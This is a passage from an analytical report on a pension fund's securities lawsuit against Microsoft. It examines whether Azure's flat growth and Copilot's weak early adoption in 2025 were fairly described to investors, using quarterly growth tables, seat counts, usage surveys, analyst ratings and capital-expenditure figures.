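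Reback's downgrade is also relevant to the fund's account of how the truth emerged, which includes the fall in Microsoft's share price on 5 February. Barron's reported that the shares were falling that day amid a broad sell-off in software stocks, then in its third day. *Microsoft and Meta earnings review and outlook* (Otto, 2026), written for S&P Global, likewise links the decline after the January results to fears that AI would disrupt the software business, and also mentions the scale of Microsoft's spending. Investors may have been marking down software companies as a group, regardless of whether they thought Microsoft had been candid.

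Ben Reitzes of Melius Research, whose firm's analysis the fund cites in its complaint, issued the second downgrade. He said that Anthropic had developed Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, in ten days, and that most people thought it worked better with Excel than Copilot did. Finviz's *Melius Downgrades Microsoft (MSFT) to Hold* quotes his conclusion that Microsoft "may need to give Copilot away just to stay relevant".

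A free Copilot would still use GPU capacity that Azure could otherwise sell, but would bring in no subscription revenue. Reitzes therefore expected lower growth and margins in Microsoft's most profitable division, and fewer quarters in which Azure beat expectations.

The Melius analyst saw drawbacks for Microsoft whether or not it spent more on chips. Karr (2026), in *Melius Research Downgrades Microsoft Corporation (MSFT) Stock to Hold*, reports his view that matching Google and Amazon would require more capital spending and could reduce free cash flow. Oninvest's *Microsoft stock received its second downgrade in a week. What went wrong?* describes him as "puzzled" that Microsoft had not raised its spending plans for the year, because he thought keeping them unchanged would stifle Azure. He also suspected that Microsoft might be limiting spending to manage its earnings.

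In March or April, with the shares near $385, Melius again lowered its target price, the price an analyst expects a share to reach, usually in about a year. AllMind's *Melius cuts Microsoft stock price target on Copilot concerns* lists the reasons as the reorganization of Copilot, higher research costs, weak sharing of intellectual property with OpenAI, and Microsoft's growing internal use of Azure capacity. The table compares the downgrades with the two favourable ratings described earlier.

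| Firm | Date in 2026 | Rating | Target price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stifel | 4 February | Cut from Buy to Hold | $392, down from $540 |
| Melius Research | 9 February | Cut from Buy to Hold | $430 |
| Melius Research | March or April | Target lowered | $400, down from $430 |
| Evercore ISI | Before the April results | Outperform, unchanged | $580 |
| TD Cowen | After the April results | Buy, unchanged | $540 |

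Reitzes's predictions have not been accurate so far. Microsoft has not made Copilot free for the customers who matter most to the argument, and paid seats doubled between January and July to more than 30 million. Azure later beat forecasts comfortably. Reitzes seems to have underestimated how much more work Microsoft could get from the chips it already had. Those gains eased the conflict between Copilot and Azure over chips without leaving either short.

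His worry about cash still applies, because Microsoft raised its spending plans. He was also right about the conflict, since Hood herself said in April that it would continue. Investors still worry about Copilot too. Herrera reported in October that they had been anxious about it after its slow start, and Microsoft gave no new seat total that month.

### The questions that divide them

Microsoft and the fund disagree mainly about Copilot. Giving chips to Copilot would hold back Azure equally whether the assistant was popular or failing, so Azure's growth rate cannot show which it was. The dispute depends on how well Copilot was selling and working in 2025, and on whether the executives described it fairly.

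Tunguz and Creative Strategies attribute Azure's slowdown in the December quarter to a shortage that new data centres would relieve, while the fund attributes it to Microsoft diverting chips to Copilot and research. Hood's October answer suggests that both causes contributed, and the quarterly growth figures may help show how much each mattered.

Reitzes and Microsoft's supporters both expect the company to keep spending heavily on chips and to use many of them itself. The supporters think the resulting software and cloud sales will justify the cost, whereas Reitzes feared that competition would force Microsoft to spend more just to keep its existing customers.

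Much like the fund, Reitzes describes a weak Copilot consuming capacity that Azure needed. But he was criticizing a strategy, while the fund has to prove fraud. A poor decision about chips can lose shareholders a great deal of money even if executives explain it openly and deceive no one.

Microsoft and some of the people who agree with it about the shortage differ on large AI customers. Nadella says he wants a broad business that doesn't depend on a few buyers. TD Cowen, however, counted a single new workload from Anthropic among its reasons for optimism, and Tunguz named his article after OpenAI's share of the backlog.

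## Whether Azure's growth levelled off, and why

Azure's growth levelled off for about a year. It stayed at 38% or 39% in constant currency from April 2025 to March 2026, then climbed to 48% over the following six months. When the pension fund sued in June 2026, the latest published figure was still from the flat period, so reporters who wrote of a plateau that month were describing the figures correctly. Microsoft did not report quarterly growth of 43% until 29 July.

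### Level growth is not level revenue

A business that takes in $100 in its first year and grows 40% in each of the next two will take in $140 and then $196. The second increase ($56) is larger than the first ($40) even though the growth rate is the same. If growth slips to 39% in the last year, revenue still rises by $54.60, to $194.60, which is a larger increase than the year before. Revenue falls only when the growth rate drops below zero.

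Azure's growth rate stayed level for a year, apart from one small dip, and its revenue never fell below that of a year earlier. According to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*, Azure took in $72.6 billion in fiscal 2025 and $101.9 billion in fiscal 2026, an increase of 40%. To grow another 40% in fiscal 2027, it would have to add about $41 billion, compared with the $29 billion it added in fiscal 2026.

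The latest quarter can be worked out in the same way. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, gives Azure's revenue for July to September 2026, the first quarter for which Microsoft reported it in dollars as part of its regular results. Dividing by 1.48 gives the revenue of a year earlier:

$33.2 billion ÷ 1.48 ≈ $22.4 billion

$33.2 billion − $22.4 billion = $10.8 billion

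At 39%, the usual rate during the year when Azure's growth rate was flat, the increase would have been about $8.7 billion. The faster growth therefore added roughly $2 billion in three months.

### The quarterly record

The growth rates below come from results Microsoft published during the period. The last row uses a slightly narrower definition of Azure that Microsoft introduced in September 2026.

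| Quarter | Results published | Growth as reported | Growth in constant currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 33% | 35% |
| April–June 2025 | 30 July 2025 | 39% | 39% |
| July–September 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 40% | 39% |
| October–December 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 39% | 38% |
| January–March 2026 | 29 April 2026 | 40% | 39% |
| April–June 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 43% | 43% |
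| July–September 2026 | 28 October 2026 | 48% | 48% |

The one-point dip in Azure's growth in the December 2025 quarter understates the slowdown. A growth rate depends partly on how well the business did in the same quarter a year earlier, and October to December 2024 had been a slow quarter for Azure, with growth of 31%. That should have made it easier to report faster growth a year later, but growth still fell.

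Compounding two years of growth avoids this problem. In constant currency, Azure's revenue in July to September 2025 was 1.39 × 1.34 = 1.86 times its level two years before, a rise of 86%. For the December quarter, the multiple was 1.38 × 1.31 = 1.81, a rise of 81%. Two-year growth then recovered to 88% in the March quarter and rose to 99% in the June quarter. Microsoft publishes rounded rates, so each result could be off by a point or so, but the fall from 86% to 81% is too large for rounding to explain.

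This slightly supports the fund's case, because something held Azure back in the last months of 2025 more than the headline rate showed. It also means that the March quarter, which looks flat in the table, was already a recovery.

Before the fund sued, Microsoft had also told investors to expect faster growth. On the call of 29 April 2026, Amy Hood forecast a "modest acceleration" in the second half of the calendar year, according to Microsoft's published transcript. Accounts in June that described only a plateau omitted this six-week-old forecast, which turned out to be too cautious.

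### Did the January figure disappoint?

The fund and Reuters, whose story Insurance Journal carried, compare the growth Microsoft reported on 28 January with different expectations. The fund says the growth fell short, while Reuters says it met expectations.

Hood had forecast growth of about 37% in constant currency, and Azure grew 38%, which she called "slightly ahead of expectations". Before adjusting for exchange rates, Microsoft reported 39% growth, which matched the analysts' forecasts that Reuters used. Some investors had still hoped for more. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley told Hood that evening that Azure was perhaps growing a little slower than expected. The fund's claim therefore holds only against higher hopes like those Weiss described.

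Investors have some reason to hope for more growth than Hood forecasts, because she tends to forecast low. Azure has beaten every forecast she has made since October 2025. Analysts' average forecasts are not much of an independent check on hers, because analysts stay close to her numbers. For the June 2026 quarter, they expected 39.6% growth on average, and Hood's range was 39% to 40%. Her range for the September quarter was 44% to 45%. 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives the analysts' average for that quarter as 44.8%.

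### Weak demand or too few machines

Azure's growth could have stalled because customers wanted less computing power or because Microsoft had too little to sell. The fund does not really argue that demand was weak, but this is worth testing, because if demand was weak, both the fund and Microsoft would be wrong about Azure.

Hood's forecasts, and her explanations for why Azure beat them, fit a shortage of machines better than a loss of customer interest. In a shortage, revenue should have risen whenever Microsoft made more machines available, whereas if customers had lost interest, the extra machines would have stood idle.

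| Quarter | Hood's forecast, constant currency | Result | Her explanation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | About 37% | 38% | Efficiency gains let Microsoft move some capacity to Azure |
| January–March 2026 | 37–38% | 39% | New capacity came into service earlier in the quarter |
| April–June 2026 | 39–40% | 43% | More work from existing chips, earlier deliveries, GitHub Copilot usage |
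| July–September 2026 | 44–45% | 48% | More work from existing chips, higher revenue per unit of AI use |

These explanations all come from Hood, and a finance chief would rather talk about a shortage of machines than a shortage of customers. But she had predicted both the shortage and the slowdown in October 2025. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*, noted at the time that the effect on Azure's customers was unclear. In April 2026 Hood predicted that growth would pick up despite the continuing shortage, because Microsoft was finding ways to bring machines into service faster. Growth picked up that same quarter. Microsoft's large Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin had opened in early April, six weeks ahead of schedule.

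Most of this evidence comes from 2026, and demand might have strengthened after the class period ended. The most useful detail for late 2025 is in the first row. According to Microsoft's January transcript, the company sold the extra capacity before the quarter ended. That would have been hard if customers were losing interest.

Demand was also strong at Microsoft's cloud rivals. Alphabet reported that Google Cloud's growth rose from 34% in July to September 2025 to 48% in October to December. Over the same two quarters, Amazon reported that growth at its cloud business, AWS, rose from 20% to 24%. Azure's growth fell from 40% to 39%. The three businesses are not directly comparable, because AWS is the largest and Google's figure includes its office software. Even so, a general drop in demand for cloud computing can't explain Azure's dip, since growth at the other two sped up.

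The comparison helps Microsoft less than it first appears to, because growth rates alone cannot distinguish customers who went to Google or Amazon because Azure lacked chips from those who simply preferred those companies. Azure sold capacity so quickly in December that many buyers seem to have still been waiting, even if others had gone elsewhere.

Azure's growth fell in the December quarter even though Microsoft added nearly a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, which the shortage does not easily explain. Karl Keirstead of the bank UBS called the amount extraordinary on the January call. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Part of the reason growth fell may be delay, since a new building earns nothing until Microsoft has installed and tested the machines. The rest has to do with who received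 the machines.

### What Hood's estimate is worth

In January, Hood estimated that Azure's growth "would have been over 40" percent if Azure had received all the new GPUs of the previous six months. Her estimate is the closest thing to a public measurement of how much the allocation of chips reduced Azure's growth.

In the September 2025 quarter, Azure grew 40% as reported and 39% in constant currency. On Hood's estimate, Microsoft's decision to give chips to Copilot and to its researchers was enough by itself to make Azure's growth rate dip when it would otherwise have risen further. That supports the fund's account of what happened to Azure, but it doesn't show why Microsoft made the decision or whether Copilot was in trouble.

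The forgone revenue may have been small. One percentage point of growth equals 1% of Azure's revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. Azure's revenue averaged about $18 billion a quarter in fiscal 2025 ($72.6 billion for the year), so a point was worth around $180 million. Growth of 41% instead of 39% would have added some $360 million, less than half of one percent of Microsoft's revenue that quarter. But "over 40" is a minimum, and if the true figure was 45%, the forgone revenue was about $1.1 billion.

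The estimate is also limited to six months' worth of new GPUs, leaving out CPUs and older machines. It assumes that customers would have bought everything Microsoft offered, so it can't be evidence of demand. The quick sale of the extra capacity in the December quarter is better evidence of that.

Hood's order of priorities put Azure's customers behind Microsoft's researchers. That is also hard to reconcile with the Wall Street Journal report, quoted by the fund, that Microsoft rationed the training of its own models to protect those customers.

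A remark Hood made in January may explain how both accounts could be true. Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein asked how Microsoft could be sure of earning back what it spent on AI hardware. She replied that many of the GPUs it was buying were "already contracted for most of their useful life", including those for some of its largest customers. Microsoft could hardly take those GPUs back for Copilot, so OpenAI and others with long contracts would have kept theirs, and the shortage would have fallen on Microsoft's own model builders and on Azure customers who had not reserved capacity. This is an inference that the fund does not make, and it would narrow the fund's claim to Azure customers without reservations.

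### How growth reached 48%

On the October 2026 call, Keirstead asked Hood what explained the numbers. In the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), she mostly credited getting more out of machines Microsoft already had. Engineers had made the GPUs more efficient, and the company gave much of the freed capacity to Foundry, the Azure service that lets customers use AI models and build software on them. Foundry's revenue more than tripled from a year earlier.

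Azure's growth sped up even though new equipment was running late. Some of the capacity Microsoft had expected to lease from other companies did not arrive, and capital expenditure came to $45.2 billion instead of the $50 billion or more that Hood had forecast.

Hood also gave a reason unrelated to capacity. Microsoft charges for AI models by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and revenue per token was higher than she had expected. Customers were choosing better and more expensive models, including new ones from OpenAI. Some of the acceleration therefore came from price rather than volume. Hood did not say how much, and she warned that token prices could move again. Still, one would not expect prices to rise if demand were weak.

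Her comments about CPUs are more awkward for Microsoft. Engineers had found "underutilized capacity" among its existing processors, and the company sold it within the quarter. Microsoft had been telling investors for a year that it could not meet demand, while part of its equipment was apparently idle. The demand was real, since customers bought the capacity as soon as it appeared, but the shortage existed partly because Microsoft had not used its machines well. It is unclear how much of Azure's lost growth in late 2025 Microsoft could have recovered without buying more chips or taking any from Copilot.

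Similar work reduced the competition for chips between Azure and Copilot. According to Satya Nadella, the systems behind Copilot handled over 50% more work in the September quarter than in the June quarter on the same equipment, while daily users rose by nearly 50%. If each user asked for about as much as before, Copilot would have needed no more chips. Users were probably asking for more, since the number of tasks they gave Copilot nearly doubled from July. Still, the efficiency gains met much of the extra demand, which a year earlier might have taken chips from Azure.

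### What counts as Azure now

Microsoft changed the definition of Azure shortly before it reported the 48%, but the new definition did not produce the acceleration. If anything, the change made Azure's growth look slightly slower.

The company announced the change on 2 September 2026, along with the merger of its three reporting segments into two. eWeek explains that GitHub's cloud services, other developer tools and the Security Copilot assistant moved from Azure to the Microsoft 365 commercial line. Healthcare products moved to a line called Industry solutions. Azure now consists mainly of pay-as-you-go computing power and AI services, plus virtual desktops.

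Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue* puts growth for the June 2026 quarter at 43% under the old definition and 42% under the new one. In July, Hood forecast growth of about 45% for the following quarter, and under the new definition the forecast became 44% to 45%, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软拆旧立新*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The usual comparison of 43% with 48% therefore mixes two definitions. Under the new definition, growth rose six points in one quarter, from 42% to 48%.

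GitHub Copilot appears to explain little of the acceleration in Azure's growth, although Hood said in July that its new usage-based pricing had helped Azure beat her forecast. In the restated figures, removing GitHub and the other products lowers growth by about one point, both for the quarter in which Azure grew 43% and for the whole fiscal year, from 41% to 40%. As far as rounded figures can show, GitHub added about as much to Azure's growth before the new prices as after them.

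The Next Web (2026) reports restated Azure revenue of $29.42 billion for the June quarter, and Wheatley gives $33.17 billion for the September quarter, an increase of $3.75 billion. The growth rates imply that revenue rose by only about $1.7 billion between the same two quarters of 2025, from about $20.7 billion to $22.4 billion.

They also allow a rough check on the dip. Taking the September 2025 and June 2026 quarters away from the fiscal-year total leaves the six months from October to March:

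$101.9 billion − $22.4 billion − $29.4 billion = $50.1 billion

If Azure's revenue had grown by the same percentage each quarter from $22.4 billion to $29.4 billion, it would have totalled about $51.4 billion over those six months. Actual revenue was about $1.3 billion lower, then caught up in the spring. Cloud revenue doesn't arrive evenly, so the $1.3 billion doesn't measure what Microsoft's choices cost. But the shortfall, like the two-year growth rates, places the slow period in the middle of the fiscal year.

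The new reporting makes it easier in one way, and harder in another, to track how Microsoft allocates its GPUs. GitHub Copilot used to count towards Azure, so Microsoft could move GPUs from outside customers to its own coding assistant while the revenue stayed in the same line. Now such a move would lower Azure's growth. But Azure and Microsoft 365 Copilot now belong to the same segment, which combines their costs and profits, so investors can no longer compare the profit margins of the two segments that used to contain them.

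### The figures still to come

Hood has forecast growth of 49% to 50% for October to December 2026, and Microsoft should report the result in January. Growth of 50% would be weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears, because the comparison is with a quarter in which Azure grew 38%, the lowest rate of the flat period. Compounded over two years, the forecast comes to a rise of about 106% to 107%, compared with 106% for the September quarter, which implies that growth will hold steady at its new pace. The forecast also depends on savings that Hood admitted her engineers still had to find.

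The first half of 2027 will be a harder test. The leased GPUs that failed to arrive on time should be in service by then, and Azure's growth will be measured against stronger quarters. If the GPUs arrive and growth holds up, that will be further evidence that capacity was the limit throughout 2026. If growth drops sharply while new capacity goes unsold, demand will have become the limit. It would help if Microsoft reported the number of tokens it sells separately from their price, because a rise in prices can otherwise look like a rise in demand.

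Unlike those results, Microsoft's internal records could show what was happening in the autumn of 2025, the period that matters most for Azure's part in the lawsuit. The useful records would give the share of GPUs and CPUs that went to Azure, Copilot and research each month, how busy those machines were, and how many Azure orders the company delayed or refused. A long queue of unfilled orders while the machines were fully used would confirm the shortage. Records of when executives decided to favour Copilot, and the reasons they wrote down, would show whether they were meeting demand for a popular product or trying to fix a weak one.

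## Whether Copilot was doing worse than investors were told

Copilot's sales were growing in 2025, as Microsoft told investors, but from a small base the company did not disclose until January 2026. Surveys and employees' accounts from around the same time suggest that many people who had Copilot preferred another assistant or rarely opened it.

### What the 2025 figures counted

The table lists the main measures Microsoft's executives used, taken from statements quoted by the City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System.

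| Measure | Figures given in 2025 | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| People using any Microsoft AI feature | 800 million a month in July, 900 million in October | Which feature they used, or whether anyone paid for it |
| People using any Copilot | 100 million a month in July, 150 million in October | How many had the paid office assistant and not a free, consumer or coding version |
| Fortune 500 companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot | 70% in September, over 90% in October | How many employees had it |
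| New seats sold in a quarter | A record in April to June | The total number of seats, or how many people used theirs |
| Daily use | More than doubled in each of two successive quarters, as of December | The level it started from |

Software companies usually count anyone who opens a product even once in a month as a monthly user, so the two largest figures in the table are poor measures of regular use as well as of sales. Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for the end of 2025. The October figures equal ten monthly users of some Copilot, and sixty users of some AI feature, for each of those seats.

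The seat record meant little without the total number of seats, because Copilot had been on sale only since 2023 and there were few earlier quarters to compare. The Fortune 500 figure was also of limited use, because once it passed 90% it could hardly rise further, however many more employees those companies signed up.

Satya Nadella came closest to describing everyday use on the October call, when he said PwC's employees had used Copilot more than 30 million times in six months. Spread over PwC's 200,000 seats and about 125 working days, that is 1.2 uses per person per day. But PwC had bought 155,000 of those seats in the latest quarter. If the people with the other 45,000 seats accounted for all the activity, each used Copilot about five times a day. Investors could not tell from Nadella's figures whether PwC's employees used Copilot occasionally or habitually.

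Outsiders had been guessing at the number of paid seats for some time. Siegler, a technology writer, quoted early estimates from equity analysts that ranged from 400,000 to 4 million.

Investors got one public warning during the class period. In early December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft had cut its sales growth targets for certain AI software, according to Axios' *Microsoft hiccup is the latest sign of AI anxiety* (2025). The shares fell by about 2%. Microsoft denied lowering quotas or targets for its salespeople, according to Tech.co's *Microsoft Cuts AI Software Sales Goals Amid Low Demand*. The fund does not cite The Information's report, and "certain AI software" covers more than Copilot, so the report is at best indirect evidence.

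### One seat in thirty

The figures Microsoft published on 28 January 2026 put Copilot's share of commercial Microsoft 365 seats at:

15 million ÷ 450 million = 0.033, or 3.3%

About 97% of those seats had no Copilot, so it is hard to dispute the fund's claim that Microsoft had failed to convert a significant percentage of its users.

Whether 3.3% was a bad result is less clear, because many of the 450 million were never likely customers. Amy Hood said in April 2025 that growth in Microsoft 365 seats came mainly from small businesses and frontline workers, such as shop or factory staff. Few employers would pay another $30 a month for each of them. If only half of the 450 million were realistic prospects, Copilot had reached 6.7% of them. As Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, the 15 million also excludes consumer subscriptions and office workers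 who used the free Copilot Chat.

Some of the other numbers Microsoft gave that day were easy to misread. It said that seat additions had risen by more than 160% in a year, which doesn't show how much the total number of seats grew. If a company sells one million seats in one quarter and 2.6 million in the same quarter a year later, additions have risen 160%, whatever the total. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) treated the figure as growth in total seats, which would put the total a year earlier at about 5.8 million.

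Microsoft also said that Purview, its compliance software, had logged 24 billion Copilot interactions in the quarter. That would be 1,600 for each of the 15 million seats, or about 25 every working day. Office 365 for IT Pros called the statistic meaningless. The site later explained in *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026) that many of the logged events are automatic, such as when Word generates a summary the user didn't request.

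### What users and employees reported

Six days after the January results, The Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft’s pivotal AI product is running into big problems* collected most of the outside evidence that the fund now relies on. Its main statistics came from Recon Analytics, a market research firm that had surveyed more than 150,000 people in the United States. Between July 2025 and late January 2026, the percentage of Copilot subscribers who used it as their main assistant fell from 18.8% to 11.5%, while the percentage of paying users who put Google's Gemini first rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. People who had left Copilot said they had found better quality elsewhere, and some complained about its usage limits.

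It is unclear what the 11.5% is a percentage of. The Journal describes it as a share of Copilot's own subscribers, which would mean that almost nine in ten of them mainly used something else. TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced* describes it as a share of everyone who subscribes to an AI chatbot, which would mean that about one in nine of them put Copilot first. This second reading is much less damning, and it seems more likely because the Gemini figure given alongside the 11.5% appears to cover paying users in general. On either reading, the share fell by nearly two-fifths in six months.

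The survey is also poorly suited to measuring sales of a product that employers buy. Recon Analytics describes it as a survey of consumers and "prosumers", people who choose tools for their own work, and says it does not measure enterprise contracts. It covers only customers in the United States. The survey is good evidence that Americans with a choice were turning to other assistants, but it reveals little about how many seats Microsoft was selling.

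Microsoft doubled Copilot's paid seats in the first half of 2026, but the share of Recon Analytics' respondents who named Copilot as their main AI tool for work had been flat or slightly falling since August 2025. In June 2026 that share was about 4%, compared with 8% for Gemini and 21% for ChatGPT. Recon says this pattern fits a product that people have but don't choose. PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* took a similar view in July, noting that Copilot spreads from work to home most easily among people who already use a lot of Microsoft software.

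The Journal also quoted a note by analysts at Citi Research, who found that some companies were using only about 10% of the Copilot seats they paid for. TechFinitive's article misreported this finding as only 10% of all Copilot seats being in use. Jared Spataro disputed Citi's findings and said daily use had grown tenfold in a year, but would not give specific figures.

A Microsoft spokesperson told TechFinitive that usage was up more than tenfold. The company maintained that most paid seats were in use but did not publish the percentage, which would have settled the matter. If 51% of the 15 million seats were active, Microsoft's claim would be true even though more than seven million were idle.

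Current and former employees told the Journal that the various Copilots worked badly together and that their names confused people. People familiar with Microsoft's own customer surveys said the surveys showed the same confusion. These surveys may matter more than the outside polls because they suggest that Microsoft had its own evidence of one of the problems on the fund's list. The article does not specify when Microsoft ran the surveys or which executives saw the results.

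The fund quotes the article selectively. It repeats the account of Nadella's frustrated email to Rajesh Jha but omits the next sentence, which says that Microsoft fixed the fault Nadella had described, although similar ones persisted. It also leaves out Spataro's reply to Citi.

Pam Maynard, a Microsoft executive responsible for the company's own adoption of AI, said the adoption rate in its sales organization had risen from about 20% to more than 70% in a year. So around the start of 2025, roughly four in five of the people selling Microsoft's products had not yet adopted its AI tools. The fund does not use this detail, though it may be as telling as any it does use. The later rise is impressive but not entirely spontaneous, since Microsoft had told managers to ask about AI use in performance discussions.

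### What "market share" means for Copilot

The fund's claim that Copilot was losing market share rests partly on a drop from 14.3% to 8.7% reported by First Page Sage, a marketing firm. The fund does not explain how the firm arrived at those numbers, which depend heavily on the method used.

Several other organizations have measured Copilot's popularity. Windows Latest (2026) reported website traffic data from the analytics company Similarweb. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for the research institute Epoch AI, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. S&P Global (2025) asked Americans who used AI tools which ones they had tried.

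| Source | Date | What it measured | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | Late 2025 | AI users who had used it | 26% | 73% | About 40% |
| Windows Latest | January 2026 | Share of visits to chatbot websites | 1.1% | 64.5% | 21% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | US adults who used it in the past week | 11% | 31% | 21% |
| Recon Analytics | June 2026 | Respondents' main AI tool for work | 4% | 21% | 8% |

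Estimates of Copilot use range from about 1% to 26%. The lowest comes from a method that misses everyone who uses Copilot inside Word or Outlook, and the highest includes people who may have tried it only once. None of these estimates measures paid seats in offices.

The estimates agree better on rank, and all of them put Copilot behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, found much the same in a survey of 1,999 American AI users that June. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%, leaving 17% for Copilot and all other products combined. The estimates also agree somewhat on direction. Similarweb's figure for Copilot fell by about a quarter during 2025, from 1.5% to 1.1%.

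Microsoft looked stronger in the market for workplace subscriptions. In its reply to TechFinitive, it compared its 15 million seats with 7 million for ChatGPT's work version and about 8 million for Gemini. Microsoft supplied its rivals' figures during an argument, and figures from one point in time can't show whether its lead was shrinking. Still, they weaken the fund's claim considerably. Copilot's decline among individuals choosing a chatbot doesn't establish that it was also losing ground with companies.

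An employer's decision can lead people to use an AI tool they wouldn't choose themselves. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that people whose employer pays for an AI subscription are far more likely to use AI for work than people on free versions. The finding covers all AI assistants, so it can't show that employees were using their Copilot seats, but it is a reason not to assume that the seats went unused.

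### Microsoft's own models

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI group, did not dispute the Journal's report that the company's flagship model trailed rivals on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. He replied that the team building the models had existed only since 2024 and had lacked computing power until recently because new data centres take so long to build.

One would expect a young team with too few chips to trail OpenAI and Google. The newspaper did not name the model or the tests, so there is no specific ranking to update. Microsoft has kept developing its own MAI models. In September 2026 it published a code of conduct that bars these models from resisting human control or setting their own goals, 陆 reports, but the code has no bearing on how well they perform.

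Nadella has meanwhile been telling investors that the choice of model matters less than what a company builds around it. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, quotes him in July calling models "an input". That approach can succeed even if MAI never catches up, provided other developers keep supplying Microsoft on good terms.

### Copilot since January 2026

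In February, Spataro defended the separation between the work and consumer versions of Copilot, telling the Journal that it was deliberate and kept people's work and personal information apart. Six weeks later, on 17 March, the newspaper reported that Microsoft was reorganizing its teams to unify the two versions. Microsoft also announced that month that Jha would retire after more than 35 years at the company. According to 陆, Microsoft combined chat, Cowork, Autopilot and Code into a single Copilot during the September quarter.

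The reorganization makes the employees' complaints about divided teams more believable, since Microsoft changed the arrangement they had criticized. It does not prove that Spataro was wrong, because Microsoft could have kept personal and work data apart and still wanted its teams to cooperate.

Sales picked up sharply over the same period. The percentages below all use the January total of 450 million Microsoft 365 seats because, as Office 365 for IT Pros noted, Microsoft did not update that number in April.

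| Results published | Paid Copilot seats | Added since the previous results | Share of 450 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | 15 million | Not disclosed | 3.3% |
| 29 April 2026 | 20 million | About 5 million | 4.4% |
| 29 July 2026 | Over 30 million | About 10 million | 6.7% |
| 28 October 2026 | No total given | Not disclosed | Unknown |

In July, Nadella said the 30 million seats reflected customers' confidence in Microsoft (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*). Law (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, called the results Microsoft's clearest answer yet to whether people were paying for Copilot and actually using it, but the seat count shows only whether they were paying.

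It does not fully answer the first half either, because seats had become cheaper. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in April that many customers were paying 20% to 40% less than the list price of $30 a month. At list price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. If every customer had a discount in that range, the total would be between $6.5 billion and $8.6 billion. Discounts are normal in business software, but some customers who signed up in 2026 may have been drawn by the price as much as the product.

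Microsoft has given more evidence of Copilot use this year, though again mostly as rates of change. TechCrunch's *Microsoft says it has over 20M paid Copilot users* quotes Nadella in April saying that queries per user had risen nearly 20% in a quarter and that weekly engagement had matched Outlook's. Outlook has far more users than Copilot, so he was presumably comparing how often each product's users return. If so, this is a stronger claim than anything Microsoft said in 2025.

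In October 2026, Microsoft went back to reporting Copilot's growth rates without totals. 陆 reports that Copilot's daily users had risen more than fivefold in a year. Millward adds that the number of customers paying for Copilot by usage had grown more than 75% in the quarter. Microsoft may have dropped the seat total because it now charges by usage as well as by the seat, which makes seats a less complete measure of sales. Without the seat total, investors again have no figure that puts the growth rates in proportion.

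### Do the later gains bear on 2025?

Microsoft can fairly argue that the gains of 2026 grew out of the progress it described in 2025. Large employers usually test software on a few teams before buying it for everyone, so some of the seats sold in the spring probably followed trials that began during the class period. Customers would not have doubled the number of seats within six months if they had found Copilot useless. Nadella's talk of momentum in July 2025 looks more reasonable now than it did in February 2026.

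But customers in 2026 were buying a much-changed product, as Mat McBride said in June, and often at a lower price. To the extent that Microsoft credits the new sales to its improvements to Copilot, it concedes that the earlier version needed them.

The October figure also makes Copilot's usage in 2025 look weak. If daily users rose more than fivefold in the year to September 2026, Copilot had less than a fifth as many in September 2025, two months after Nadella told investors about "strong usage intensity". Paid seats doubled between January and July 2026, but even if they tripled over the full year, the number of daily users grew much faster.

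One explanation is that a far smaller share of paid seats was in daily use in 2025 than now. If so, Citi's idle seats were probably part of a wider pattern, and even the modest total of 15 million overstated how many people regularly used Copilot. The other explanation is that the October count includes people without a paid seat, or users of the tools that Microsoft had just merged into Copilot, in which case the fivefold rise is weak evidence about paying customers in either year.

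## Whether the spending on data centres is paying off

Microsoft's sales and profits have kept growing while it builds data centres, but it is too early to know whether the buildings and chips will earn back their cost. Most of the money goes on equipment whose cost Microsoft deducts from profit over several years, and the chips bought since mid-2025 are still early in that period.

The pension fund counts the rise in capital expenditure as part of the cost of repairing Copilot. That can't be confirmed from the spending totals, because a GPU costs the same whichever product uses it.

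### What Microsoft has spent

| Quarter | Fiscal quarter | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | FY25 Q1 | $20.0 billion |
| October–December 2024 | FY25 Q2 | About $22.6 billion |
| January–June 2025 | FY25 Q3 and Q4 | About $45.6 billion over the two quarters |
| July–September 2025 | FY26 Q1 | $34.9 billion |
| October–December 2025 | FY26 Q2 | $37.5 billion |
| January–March 2026 | FY26 Q3 | $31.9 billion |
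| April–June 2026 | FY26 Q4 | $41 billion |
| July–September 2026 | FY27 Q1 | $45.2 billion |

The first figure comes from Converge Digest, a trade publication. The two approximate figures follow from the $88.2 billion total for FY25 and the 66% rise in the December 2025 quarter. The four quarters of FY26 add up to about $145 billion, 65% more than in FY25.

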